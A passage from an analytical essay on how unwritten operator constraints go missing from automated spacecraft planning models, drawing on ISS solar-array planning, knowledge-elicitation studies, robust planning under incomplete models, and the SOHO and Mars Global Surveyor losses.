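Long structural members called longerons keep each array in tension. If some are in shadow while others are in sunlight, they expand by different amounts, which can destroy the array. The danger depends on the current angles and on how long each longeron has already been in shadow. The planner therefore cannot look up the answer in advance, and SACE checks this constraint only after it has built the whole plan.

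*ICKEPS 2012 Challenge Domain* (Frank, 2012) describes the same planning problem for a competition between teams that build planning models. The specification represents longeron shadowing as another colour table and mentions only in a footnote that the damage builds up over time. This was probably a deliberate simplification, but a modeller working only from the specification would have built a planner that did not track how long each longeron had been in shadow.

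Frank also acknowledges that the written preferences rank the possible colours for a single array but not every combination for four arrays that share a joint. Where the preferences fall short, he tells competitors to score each array from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and choose the combination with the lowest total. Under this rule, four arrays that score 3 each would tie with three that score 1 and one that scores 9, since both total 12, but a controller might well prefer one combination to the other.

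The specification also gives no explicit criterion for comparing complete plans. Controllers had been producing such plans for years, so they presumably had some idea of what made one good.

Besides using documents, Reddy and colleagues held conference calls with the controllers twice a week and visited Mission Control to watch them work. They call this close coordination the major reason for SACE's success. The rules also changed considerably over two years. For example, after somebody found metal shavings in one of the large joints, controllers needed to turn it as little as possible. A team that had interviewed the controllers only at the start would have missed this change.

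### Letting operators write the model

If knowledge is lost between the operator and the modeller, one remedy is to have the same person do both jobs. The team that built the planner for Deep Space 1, which was working to a compressed schedule, had already found it difficult to acquire this knowledge. Smith, Rajan and Muscettola (1997) concluded in *Knowledge acquisition for the onboard planner of an autonomous spacecraft* that their planning framework was adequate for the mission, but that methods and tools for acquiring and checking the knowledge in it were still open problems.

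*Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes a planner that could query "planning experts" for information missing from its own model. These were software modules, such as the spacecraft's navigation system. An engineer's private worry about the camera would have affected a plan only if it had been included in the model or one of those modules. The reasoning software could move unchanged to another mission, but each mission would need new models, so a team would have to collect much of the knowledge again.

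In *Representing Spacecraft Mission Planning Knowledge in Aspen*, Smith, Sherwood and colleagues (1998) identify getting knowledge from operations staff as a bottleneck, which they tried to remove by letting those staff build the models themselves. The modelling language of ASPEN, JPL's planner, uses terms natural to operators and requires almost no understanding of how the planner searches. According to Tech Briefs, a model is a plain-text file that defines activities, resources and states, and users can change it without recompiling the planner.

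Someone with a background in operations and no expertise in AI used ASPEN's modeling language to build models for two missions. One was Earth Observing One, and *Using ASPEN to Automate EO-1 Activity Planning* (Sherwood, Govindjee and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team encoded the satellite's operations. This shows that an operator could use the language, but not that the operator included every constraint, since a language that is easy to use does not help people recall rules they follow without thinking.

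The problem persists. *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) describes a continuing effort at JPL to help ground teams give spacecraft goals instead of timed commands. An operator who writes each command can respect an unstated limit by choosing and timing the commands carefully. If she supplies only a goal, the planner makes those choices, so the limit has to be in the model.

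### Asking a fixed set of questions

Bonasso and Boddy designed a different approach for the station's spacewalk and power controllers, who had little or no understanding of automated planning. In their scheme, the software asks the controller questions and builds the model from her answers. Bonasso and Boddy had already spent a year describing the basic procedures and the types of object involved.

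The worked example is again the spacewalk to retrieve a light. The controller selects the procedure, chooses its purpose from a list and picks any tools from a catalogue. To find the preconditions, the software prompts the controller to specify which items the astronaut should have and which people or objects need to be in the same place.

Next, the controller narrows the object type to this particular kind of light. She selects what the astronaut's bag will contain afterwards, enters a duration and types a short description. The software can then write the activity in a standard planning language.

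Bonasso and Boddy based their questions on common kinds of condition (possession, location and containment) and deliberately avoided open-ended questions, such as what conditions must be true before the procedure. The software can easily convert the answers into a model. However, a controller answering these questions is never asked about the temperature of the light or how long the astronaut has already been outside, so she could answer every question correctly and still produce a model that permits a dangerous plan.

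The design also treats every condition as a precondition "for now", because Bonasso and Boddy had not yet worked out how to ask about time. A precondition has to hold only when the activity starts, but the amateur radios have to stay off for the whole spacewalk. Even if a controller volunteered that rule, the design could only require the radios to be off at the start.

She could mention the rule in the free-text description at the end, but the software copies this description into the finished model as a comment. The planner does not use comments, so the rule would have no effect on any plan.

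Bonasso and Boddy also planned to validate the models by running a planner on various situations and diagnosing the cases where it could not find a valid plan. This should catch an overly strict precondition or an omitted effect. A missing constraint makes a plan easier to find, so this check would probably not detect it.

The developers expected the fixed questions to become too restrictive as the models grew, and wanted to let users edit the activities directly. They were still writing the software in 2010, so their account contains no results from real controllers.

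### What experts leave out

Studies of other experts suggest that the open-ended question Bonasso and Boddy avoided would draw seriously incomplete answers. With long practice, people stop paying conscious attention to many of their own decisions, so they do not think to mention them.

Maura Sullivan, Richard Clark and colleagues tested this with surgeons in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014). They filmed three experts teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. They then interviewed these experts and three other surgeons in detail, and compiled a reference list of 46 steps from the results.

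While teaching, the experts omitted an average of 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge on the list, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time. Clark and another group had earlier found omissions of about 70 per cent when trauma surgeons described how to place a temporary shunt in a leg artery.

The detailed interviews used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out the thinking behind skilled work. The interviewer typically lets the expert describe the task freely, then goes back over it and asks what she noticed, what she decided, and which alternatives she rejected and why. Other experts may then check and correct the result. In the airway study, the experts described 44 per cent of the listed steps unprompted and 66 per cent when prompted.

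This is a large improvement, but the experts still left out about a third of the list on average. The list came from interviews with the same six surgeons, so it could not include a step that none of them mentioned, and the true omission rate may have been higher.

Interviewing more people helps but still leaves gaps. Chao and Salvendy (1994) recorded six expert programmers at work and then asked them to explain what they had done. A single expert's explanation covered at most 41 per cent of the steps in diagnosing a fault, 53 per cent in debugging and 29 per cent in interpreting a program. All six explanations together covered 87, 88 and 62 per cent.

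If each expert reports a share $p$ of the steps and their omissions are independent, then six experts together should report

$$1-(1-p)^6$$

With the single-expert figures, the formula predicts about 96, 99 and 87 per cent. The combined accounts fell well short of that, most of all for interpretation, possibly because experts in the same field tend to leave out the same things. The comparison is rough because the single-expert figures are upper limits. The typical expert may have reported less, which would lower the predictions too. If omissions also overlap on a flight team, a second interview with a colleague who trained alongside the first operator will add less than the formula predicts.

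Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on spacecraft operators, and the percentages may not carry over. Much of a surgeon's skill is manual, and surgeons have to teach while performing or picturing a physical task. Spacecraft operators work in teams and have to justify their plans at meetings, so they get more practice at stating their reasons. However, the surgeons left out decisions even more often than actions, and a planner especially needs to know about decisions because they include the conditions under which an expert would act differently.

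### Giving a schedule instead of a limit

People can also answer a question fully without providing the constraint. Clevenger, Bristol and colleagues describe this in *NASA Flight Planning Branch Space Shuttle Lessons Learned* among payload developers, the teams responsible for the Space Shuttle's experiments. Flight planners wanted to know each experiment's real limits, such as which way the Shuttle had to point and for how long. As missions became more complex, developers began to adjust their stated requirements to what they expected the flight plan to allow, in effect scheduling the experiments themselves.

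On STS-95, a Shuttle flight in 1998, two experiments, IEH-3 and SOLCON, needed the Shuttle to point in conflicting directions. The planners worked closely with IEH-3's developer to replace an instruction to schedule it at a certain point with specific requirements. They could then fit the two experiments together, partly by turning the Shuttle by ground command while the crew slept. IEH-3 achieved 188 per cent of its science requirement, and SOLCON achieved 125 per cent of its own.

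These results are impressive, but the planners chose the example themselves, and nobody knows what the experiments would have achieved with the original instructions. Clevenger and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much science other flights lost. They discuss constraints that were tighter than necessary, which waste opportunities but do not by themselves endanger the vehicle.

The same habit can also hide a limit that matters for safety. Suppose a developer asks to run an instrument at 14:00 because it needs two hours to cool after a manoeuvre that normally happens at noon. If a planner later moves the manoeuvre to 13:00 and leaves the instrument at 14:00, the plan still satisfies the request, but the instrument has only one hour to cool. The model included the requested time but not the cooling time that was the reason for it.

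Shuttle planners learned to ask for the reasons behind requirements. On science flights, the requirements documents often lacked information the planners needed, so they held repeated discussions with the scientists. If the stated requirements left too little room to schedule an experiment, they negotiated over which ones were hard constraints and which were "desirements". The flights that serviced the Hubble Space Telescope needed less of this extra work because their requirements were well documented and included the reasons. Clevenger and colleagues credit these requirements, along with clear agreements between the NASA centres, for making it possible to plan complex missions efficiently. The Hubble teams had the advantage of returning to the same telescope several times.

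### Preferences that form when people see a plan

David Smith (2012) argues in *Planning as an Iterative Process* that experts often don't yet have the knowledge that the methods so far assume they have. He describes how the scientists who planned each day's work for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity began without a clear idea of what the rover could achieve, which goals to choose or how much each goal was worth. They settled these questions by proposing and examining different options.

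Smith thinks that questioning the scientists about their preferences would probably annoy them and would make very slow progress. They might not be aware of some preferences, or of what those preferences implied. He suggests showing them plans and letting them criticise them. Scientists usually pick out parts to keep or change rather than choosing one whole plan over another, and these reactions produce new constraints. A scientist might ask to keep three activities but finish one of them before 16:00, or agree to a pair of observations only if energy is left over after the main goals.

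For this to work, a planner has to return several plans that differ in ways people care about, since near-copies would provoke the same reaction. It also has to answer questions about the plans. Explaining why an activity is in the plan is fairly easy. Explaining why one activity comes before another, or what would happen if the team delayed an activity until the afternoon, is harder. To answer some of these questions, the planner has to change the plan, or build another with an extra constraint, and compare the two.

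Smith argues from experience with rover planning and earlier research into how people express preferences, and he reports no experiment of his own. His argument is about scientific preferences, which change with the rover's condition and with each discovery, whereas a hard limit on a motor does not depend on anyone's reaction to a plan.

Still, his argument probably applies to some safety constraints. An operator may know that a heater strains a joint and that a certain manoeuvre loads the same joint, but not consider the two effects in combination until a plan schedules them together. An interviewer could not have obtained a rule against the combination before then, because the operator had not formed one. She would also need to see the plan in enough detail, since she could not spot the conflict in a summary that left out the heater.

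People shown a plan may not object to it quickly. Deep Space 1's camera test existed for more than a year before the project rejected it. It is unclear from the published account when the people worried about the camera's temperature first looked at the plan.

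## How does a missing constraint lead to an unsafe plan?

A missing constraint becomes dangerous only when a plan includes something the constraint would have ruled out, passes its checks, and runs on the spacecraft. These steps follow from how planners work, and theorists have proved some of them for simple kinds of model, but theory cannot show how often all three happen in flight. For more than a year, the Remote Agent team tested a plan that switched off Deep Space 1's camera, but it did no harm because it never ran on the spacecraft.

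### An invented example

An invented spacecraft takes images after each radio pass, the period when it is in contact with Earth. Its planning model allows imaging to start at any of 12 times, spaced 5 minutes apart, from 0 to 55 minutes after the pass ends. The operators always wait at least 20 minutes because, years ago, the camera reset itself when they started it soon after a pass. They never found the cause. The wait isn't in any document or in the planning model.

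In the model, imaging requires that the pass has ended, the camera is on and the spacecraft is pointing at the target. A start at 5 minutes can meet all three conditions. The planner has no category for times that are allowed but unwise, so it treats the four starts before 20 minutes (0, 5, 10 and 15) the same as the eight later ones.

What happens next depends on the planner's objective, the measure by which it prefers one valid plan to another. A planner that picks a start at random errs one time in three. If its choices after three passes are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe start is

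$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{19}{27} \approx 0.70$$

A planner that schedules activities as early as possible starts imaging 0 minutes after every pass, which is too soon. A planner that schedules imaging as late as possible never makes this mistake, even though its model is missing the same constraint. The operators never made it with the same model either, because they didn't use the model to decide when to start imaging.

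The share of unsafe options is a poor guide to the risk. Planners are usually designed to fit in more work or finish it sooner, as MAPGEN's "plan all" command did on the Mars rovers. Many unwritten constraints limit how much work can be done or how soon, for example by requiring a wait, extra charge in the battery or no night passes. If the model doesn't include the reason for the constraint, it represents the wait as idle time and the extra charge as unused energy, and a planner with this kind of objective will tend to schedule work that uses both. The coolant in the robot example from Sharma and colleagues drops out of the plan in much the same way.

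Whether a missing constraint leads to an unsafe plan also depends on the goals. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) points out that a model may permit a faulty sequence of actions that no planner would ever return, because the sequence doesn't achieve the goal. Designers who try to remove every such sequence can restrict the model for no benefit. That warning is fair when the goals are fixed, but spacecraft receive new goals every day or week. A missing constraint can therefore be harmless for years, then lead to an unsafe plan the first time a scientist asks for an image right after a pass.

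Next, a program checks each activity in the plan against the model's constraints, finds no violation and accepts the plan. A second, independently written checker would catch mistakes in the first program's logic, but if it used the same list of constraints, it would also fail to detect the missing one. A detailed simulation helps only if it includes the missing limit or the physics behind it.

Finally, the spacecraft starts its camera too soon. The camera may reset immediately, which reveals the problem, or it may suffer damage that nobody notices until later. It may also work normally, which hides the risk. If an early start resets the camera one time in ten, a planner that always starts it immediately has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, of completing ten passes without a reset. The team would then have ten successful passes as evidence for a practice that its operators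 had avoided for years.

The operators may have taken thousands of images without trouble, but always after the wait, so their record also provides very little evidence that the camera is safe at the other start times the model allows.

### Why nothing looks wrong

If the modeller had known about the wait but typed 60 minutes instead of 20, no start time would remain. The planner would report that it could not find a plan, and somebody would look for the reason. If she had typed 40, the planner would still have four start times and would waste up to 20 minutes after each pass. People might not notice that for a long time. Still, the mission would lose observing time rather than hardware, and the mistake would become obvious as soon as it left no plan.

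Leaving a constraint out of a planning model never removes a plan that reaches the goal, and it may add some. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) proves the underlying result for a standard kind of planning model, in which actions have preconditions and make facts true or false. If a modeller adds a precondition, every plan that works afterwards also worked before, because the looser model permits every action that the stricter one does. Forgetting a precondition often makes planning easier too, since there are more plans to find.

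The same result covers missing effects. The planner loses plans if the modeller forgets that an action makes something useful true, but forgetting that an action spoils something a later action needs allows plans that the complete model would rule out.

| Modelling mistake | Number of valid plans | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a condition that is not real | Same or fewer | Possibly no plan |
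| Forgetting a useful effect | Same or fewer | Possibly no plan |
| Forgetting a real condition | Same or more | A plan |
| Forgetting a harmful effect | Same or more | A plan |

In these models, actions can only require facts to be true. If an action can also require a fact to be false, such as requiring that a radio not be on, forgetting an effect can increase or decrease the number of plans. The result for forgotten preconditions still holds.

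A missing constraint is in one respect easier to deal with than a model that has no solution, because there is a plan to inspect. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) observes that an unsolvable model leaves no plan to inspect while debugging. But a planner that fails to find a plan reports the failure every time, whereas a missing constraint produces a complete plan with no warning that it needs checking. An operator who reads the plan may spot the early start, but that depends on her attention.

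Researchers were late to build model-repair tools for this kind of error. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, call a plan negative if it works in the flawed model but not in reality. An earlier tool by three of these researchers handled only the opposite case, in which the model wrongly rejects a workable plan. Their new tool finds the smallest set of changes to the model that blocks every negative plan it receives while keeping the known good plans valid.

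Somebody has to supply the negative plans and identify the action that fails in each. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) still defines the repair problem with these inputs. This is reasonable in robotics, where a robot or simulator can detect that a gripper failed to pick up an object. But a spacecraft image taken 5 minutes after a pass usually looks like a success, so only an operator who knew about the old anomaly could label the plan as negative.

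In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) show that successful actions can only rule out preconditions, and that it takes a failure to show that one exists. If an action succeeds while some condition is false, that condition cannot be a precondition. If an action fails, at least one of the conditions that were false at the time must be a precondition. If the written records of the invented mission begin after the camera reset, they contain neither an early success nor an early failure, so models with and without the 20-minute wait fit them equally well. By the definition of consistency that Juba and colleagues use, even a model with no preconditions can fit any set of successful plans, as long as it gets the effects right.

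Aineto and Scala also describe two extremes among the models that fit a given record. The pessimistic model, which they call sound, never permits a wrong step but rules out many plans that would work. The optimistic model permits every plan that might work, including some that will fail. They call it complete because it includes every workable plan, though it may lack some constraints. They suggest using the optimistic model to judge whether a plan could exist and the pessimistic one to produce plans that an agent can trust. A handwritten model with a missing precondition is optimistic about the affected action, but its users trust its plans as if it were pessimistic.

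### Putting doubts into the model

A modeller who suspects a gap can record the suspicion in the model. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011), which builds on work by Garland and Lesh, gives each action a list of possible preconditions and a list of possible effects in addition to the known ones. In the paper's example, a robot's gripper may have an internal fault that would limit it to picking up light balls, so the modeller lists "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball.

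Each item on these lists may or may not turn out to be real. With $k$ items there are $2^k$ ways to settle them all, and each gives a complete model, called a completion. The method assumes that one of the completions is the true model. The modeller gives each item a probability of being real, or accepts a default of one half. The robustness of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the completions $D_i$ in which it succeeds:

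$$R(\pi) = \sum_{i\,:\,\pi \text{ succeeds in } D_i} \Pr(D_i)$$

If the items are independent, the probability of a completion is the product of one factor per item. The factor is $p$ if the item is real in that completion and $1-p$ if it is not.

Suppose the modeller of the invented spacecraft lists three possible preconditions for imaging. At least 20 minutes may have to pass after the radio contact (probability 0.3), the data recorder may have to be idle (0.2), and a nearby heater may have to be off (0.1). There are $2^3 = 8$ completions. A plan that starts the camera immediately, with the recorder busy and the heater on, meets none of the three conditions. It succeeds only in the completion where none of them is real, so its robustness is

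$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.504$$

Moving imaging to 20 minutes after the pass meets the first condition and raises the plan's robustness to $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A planner that looks for robust plans would therefore tend to favor this delay, even though nobody has confirmed the rule.

Under this definition, a plan is valid if it succeeds in at least one completion, so the immediate start is still valid. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, note that most approaches to planning with incomplete models are similarly optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues consider validity too weak a measure of a plan's quality, so they add robustness.

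Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, use a simpler measure, the number of completions in which the plan fails. The immediate start fails in seven out of eight completions, which sounds much worse than a robustness of 0.504. The two measures differ because counting treats each uncertain item as equally likely to be real or not. If each item had a probability of one half, the robustness would be 0.125.

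One paper's example plan has three actions and five doubts, which give 32 possible versions of the planning model. By the paper's formula, the plan fails in 26 of them. Some of these failures occur only when two doubts both turn out to be real, because the second action destroys a fact that the third action needs. On a spacecraft, a heater and a manoeuvre that strain the same joint could cause this kind of failure. Two specialists could each be right that their own activity is safe by itself, and the combination would still be unsafe.

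The figure of 0.504 assumes that the three doubts are independent, but all three might come from a single theory about the old camera reset. The robustness is 0.7 if the two less likely conditions can be real only when the 20-minute wait is real, and 0.4 if at most one of the three can be real. The 2011 paper explains how a modeller could record such links between doubts but leaves them out for simplicity. A later version of *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* adds that recording them would require the modeller to know much more, so it would probably not help much in practice.

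Uncertainty about whether a constraint exists should be counted once, however many times a plan might violate that constraint. If the gripper has the fault, every attempt to pick up a heavy ball fails, and if it doesn't, every attempt succeeds. Similarly, a plan that starts the camera immediately after each of three passes, in the same conditions each time, has an overall robustness of 0.504, not $0.504^3$ (about 0.13). The earlier figure of 70 per cent came from a planner making three separate random choices about a limit that certainly existed. Here the planner's choice is fixed and the uncertainty is about whether the limit exists.

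The definition of success is a more serious problem for safety. Nguyen and colleagues assume that an action with an unmet precondition does nothing and that the rest of the plan continues. This is reasonable because a later action can then make up for a failed one. In their example, the first of two actions achieves the goal unless a doubtful precondition is real, and the second might achieve it anyway. The plan succeeds in six of the eight possible completions of the model, so its robustness is 0.75 if all completions are weighted equally. If the modeller thinks the doubtful precondition is 90 per cent likely to be real, robustness drops to 0.55.

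Most of that 0.55 comes from completions in which the first action fails and the second achieves the goal. But if a plan breaks a spacecraft's operating rule, the camera may well take the picture and be damaged, and a good picture from a later action doesn't undo the damage. A safety calculation should therefore count only the completions in which no action breaks a precondition, which have a total probability of 0.1 in this example. A planner that maximised ordinary robustness could prefer a plan that very probably breaks a rule but has a good backup.

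### The omission that nobody lists

These calculations only account for doubts that the modeller has listed. Nguyen and colleagues assume that any fact missing from an action's lists neither affects the action nor changes because of it. If the modeller lists no doubts, then $k = 0$ and the only completion is the original model, so starting the camera immediately has a robustness of 1, the highest possible score. If imaging actually has a fourth precondition that is unlisted and unmet, starting immediately is certain to violate it, but the calculated robustness is still 0.504.

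Weber and Bryce divide the facts in a model into known, possible and impossible preconditions of each action. A modeller lists only the known and possible ones, and the rest count as impossible. So if she has never thought about the time since the last pass, her model treats it as irrelevant to imaging. If the model has no fact about that time, she can't list it even as a possible precondition, because preconditions must come from the facts in the model.

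NASA mission planning needs detailed, complete models, as Nguyen and colleagues write in the later version of their paper, but building them may be less feasible than they claim. The MAPGEN developers concluded that they could not encode everything users considered when judging a plan, and the rover teams kept adding annotations as the hardware aged. A spacecraft team may therefore need to record doubts about its model just as much as the modellers for whom Nguyen and colleagues designed the method.

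John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had described the general difficulty decades earlier as the qualification problem. In *Circumscription* (1980), he asks what a program would have to know before concluding that it can cross a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. One could keep adding such conditions until the rule for using a rowboat became almost impossible to apply, and someone could still think of another.

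People get into a boat without checking everything that could go wrong. McCarthy proposed circumscription as a formal rule for this kind of reasoning. A program using this rule assumes that the only things that can prevent the crossing are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If those facts don't imply that an oar is missing, the program concludes that the boat will work. If a leak is later added to the facts, the program can withdraw that conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because anything that follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added.

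A planner assumes that the preconditions listed in its model are the only ones. McCarthy explains when this is justified. In a puzzle about crossing a river, a solver may assume that there is no bridge and that the boat is sound, because whoever set the puzzle has agreed to mention anything that matters. Someone at a real river should treat the same assumption as a guess and be ready to drop it. Operators reviewing a plan should treat the model's list of preconditions the same way, even though the planner always assumes it is complete.

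McCarthy also argues that probabilities would not avoid the problem. People settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have thought of the bridge or the sea monster, so those possibilities are not among the outcomes they assign probabilities to. The same argument applies to robustness, because a modeller can give a small probability to a possible precondition only if she has thought of it.

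She could add a catch-all condition to imaging, such as "nothing else prevents it", and give it a probability of, say, 0.05. But this would reduce the robustness of every imaging plan by the same factor, whether imaging started at 0 minutes or at 40, so it would not lead the planner to choose the later start. It might be more useful to require an operator to confirm before each plan that nothing else prevents the imaging, since she would then at least have a chance to mention the wait.

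The qualification problem, that no model can include every condition, is a weak excuse for leaving the 20-minute wait out of the invented spacecraft's model. The problem covers ordinary conditions, such as missing oars, as well as far-fetched ones, such as sea monsters, and nobody expects a mission to model the far-fetched ones. Several people already know about the wait and observe it every week. A modeller can look for conditions like this one, even though she can't make the list complete.

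### Margins and fault protection

A plan that breaks an unwritten constraint might waste a day without damaging anything. Teams add safety margins to their limits, and most spacecraft have fault protection, onboard software that detects problems and stops the activity or puts the spacecraft into a safe state.

Fault protection can often stop an unsafe plan before it harms the spacecraft. It doesn't need to include the constraint that the plan broke, but it must detect the consequences in time. When Perseverance's drivers misjudged the loose ground of Summerland Trail, many of the drives ended in faults, but the rover later drove on.

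A margin helps when it applies to the same quantity as the missing constraint. Extra battery charge does not prevent the invented camera from starting too soon after a pass. A margin on time would help, but perhaps not enough. If the model requires a general gap of 15 minutes between any two activities, the camera can still start 15 minutes after a pass, which is unsafe. For a planner that chooses start times at random, the risk falls from one in three to one in nine. A planner that schedules activities as early as the model allows still errs after every pass. Only a gap of at least 20 minutes would solve the problem, and it would cover the missing constraint only by luck.

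A planner can also use up the extra battery charge that operators like to keep above the written limit. The spacecraft will then rely on any reserve built into that limit more often than its designers expected.

Fault protection responds to what its designers chose to monitor. It can catch a low battery because a sensor measures the charge, but damage that builds up slowly is harder to catch. A check on the current angles of the space station's solar arrays would miss the damage that shadows cause over time. Likewise, a check on each Perseverance drive separately cannot show how many of a wheel motor's five permitted brake events earlier drives have used.

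A planner that lacks the constraint can also make fault protection necessary far more often. Suppose the invented spacecraft's fault protection catches nine in ten early camera starts before they do harm. If operators forget the wait once in a thousand passes, the camera will be harmed on one pass in 10,000. If a planner starts the camera immediately after every pass, the camera will be harmed on one pass in ten, which is a thousand times as often with the same protection.

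Even this assumes that the protection misses early starts at random. It will miss every early start if its sensors do not measure whatever disrupted the camera years ago.

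## Do lessons from spacecraft anomalies reach the people and models that need them?

Fault protection works only if the spacecraft is in the state its designers assumed. On 24 June 1998, the operators of SOHO, a joint solar observatory of NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), unknowingly took it out of that state and lost contact with it that night. The agencies' joint investigation board found no fault on the spacecraft and traced the loss to errors on the ground (NASA/ESA, 1998).

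### The command that SOHO's operators left out

SOHO enters a safe mode automatically when something goes wrong. Simple electronics then fire thrusters to keep the spacecraft facing the Sun, and they rely on a gyroscope, Gyro A, to sense roll. Gyro B detects excessive roll and can trigger the safe mode, while Gyro C serves the main control computer.

Gyroscopes wear out, so the operators stopped them when they didn't need them. They could safely stop Gyro A as long as they enabled a software function that would restart it whenever SOHO entered safe mode. One condition therefore had to hold at every moment:

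$$\text{Gyro A is spinning} \;\lor\; \text{automatic restart is enabled}$$

The "wake" command sequence started the gyroscopes and disabled the restart function, and the "rest" sequence stopped them and enabled it again. In early 1997 the operations team, which worked for a NASA contractor, changed several sequences to reduce wear on the gyroscopes. One of these, A_CONFIG_N, had until then only reset the gyroscopes for manoeuvres after a calibration. The team gave it a new option that stopped Gyro A but did not enable the restart function.

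| Sequence | Gyro A afterwards | Automatic restart | Could safe mode sense roll? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | Spinning | Disabled | Yes |
| Rest | Stopped | Enabled | Yes |
| Wake, then the new option | Stopped | Disabled | No |

A stopped gyroscope and a disabled restart function were each normal, but dangerous in combination. The board attributed the omission to a lack of system knowledge in the person who made the change. Yet while the operations team was discussing changes to the wake and rest sequences, an engineer from SOHO's manufacturer, Matra Marconi Space, had told them by e-mail to enable the restart function every time they stopped Gyro A. The board doesn't say whether the person who wrote the new option had read the e-mail.

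It is hard to say whether this constraint was unwritten. An e-mail is not an approved document, but SOHO's manual did tell operators to use the rest sequence, so anyone who followed the manual would obey the rule without knowing it existed. Reddy and colleagues had to extract a similar hidden rule from the procedure for the space station's solar arrays. The SOHO rule was not tacit in any deep sense, since the engineer stated it plainly when the subject came up.

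The checks on the new option were weak. According to NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue*, each change was verified separately on a simulator, but the changes were never tested all together. The simulator also lacked some of the updates to SOHO's onboard software. Nobody outside the operations team knew about the change, and the sequence kept its old name, so someone skimming the day's list of sequences would not have noticed that it could now stop a gyroscope.

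The person who could write the sequence did not know the rule. The people most likely to remember it were two outside specialists, one from ESA and one from the manufacturer, who knew the spacecraft well and helped the team. They could not easily check the sequence because neither knew the programming language the team used to write it.

Nobody used the option for more than a year, so it did no harm. In April and September 1997 the team calibrated the gyroscopes the day before a manoeuvre and put them to rest in the usual way. In June 1998 a scheduling problem with NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft, led the team to calibrate immediately before a manoeuvre. The team had previously done such work in separate blocks, each within a 12-hour shift, but now combined the blocks into one continuous sequence, which needed a new script. The script used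 the new option to stop Gyro A, although there was no need to stop any gyroscope that day.

Chien and colleagues noted that most planners build plans from repeatable blocks. SOHO's team gave up whatever protection this offered when it removed the gaps between its blocks to lose as little science time as possible. Much the same objective leads a planner to remove an unexplained wait.

### Five hours to check one gyroscope

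Another modified sequence mistakenly left Gyro B on a high setting, which made SOHO appear to roll 20 times faster than it did. Vandenbussche, in *SOHO's Recovery*, dates the mistake to a change made in May 1998, whereas the NASA Safety Center treats it as part of the 1997 changes. May 1998 seems more likely. The team ran this kind of manoeuvre about every two months, so an error from early 1997 would probably have shown up sooner.

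The false reading sent SOHO into safe mode at 7:16 p.m. local time. The operators found and corrected the setting on Gyro B but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped. They then began the normal recovery, in which the main computer took over the thrusters and used Gyro A to sense roll.

While it is running, a gyroscope of this kind reports a small rotation even when the spacecraft is not rolling, so the computer subtracts a known correction, called the drift bias. For Gyro A the correction was about 2.8 millionths of a radian per second. The stopped gyroscope reported zero, and the computer interpreted the correction alone as a slow roll. It added this up for about 14½ minutes before the thrusters fired:

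$$2.83\times10^{-6}\ \text{rad/s} \times 870\ \text{s} \approx 0.0025\ \text{rad} \approx 0.14^\circ$$

The thrusters were correcting a roll error of about a seventh of a degree that did not exist. Firing could not change the reading from a stopped gyroscope, so they kept firing and set the spacecraft spinning. Gyro B, now working correctly, detected the real roll in less than a minute and triggered safe mode again at 10:35.

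Gyros A and B now gave conflicting readings. Gyro A read zero, which Vandenbussche says the operators expected in safe mode, so they decided that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off. That removed the only protection against excessive roll. When they repeated the recovery, the thrusters again spun the spacecraft up. SOHO was rolling at about 7 degrees per second by the time it entered safe mode a third time, at 12:38. This was far faster than safe mode could control, and the signal stopped five minutes later.

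The team had written instructions that would have prevented this. The operations script told them to confirm that Gyro A was spinning and to examine three frames of data stored just before SOHO entered safe mode. They did neither. SOHO could stay in safe mode for at least 48 hours, but the team began each recovery almost immediately. They also skipped the formal review that standard procedure required before anyone declared a key component failed. NASA/ESA concluded that checking Gyro A at any time in those five hours would have been enough to prevent what happened.

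The board's report helps explain why experienced people ignored these instructions. In March 1998 they had taken a similar shortcut during a recovery, which sent SOHO straight back into safe mode but caused no lasting damage. The board thought this had given them false confidence. The older control centre also could not display the stored frames conveniently, a problem reported in 1994. The new control centre could, but the team did not call up the display there and moved back to the older centre after the first alarm.

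Radar located SOHO on 23 July, and engineers picked up its signal again on 3 August. They spent 275 hours thawing its fuel tank, pointed it back at the Sun on 16 September and restored normal operations on 25 September. All twelve instruments still worked after exposure to temperatures from about −120 to +100 °C, but two of the three gyroscopes had failed, and the last one failed in December. The team had made the change that contributed to the loss of contact in order to preserve the gyroscopes. By February 1999, engineers had written software that let SOHO fly without gyroscopes.

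### How a deleted limit led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor had been working for ten years, longer than any other spacecraft sent to Mars, when it fell silent in November 2006. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to a small discrepancy in the spacecraft's computer memory. Its two redundant control systems were meant to hold identical settings, but in September 2005 operators entered a new pointing direction for the main antenna with slightly different precision on each. The difference had no practical effect. Somebody later noticed it in a full memory readout, and in June 2006 the team sent a correction, but to the wrong memory addresses.

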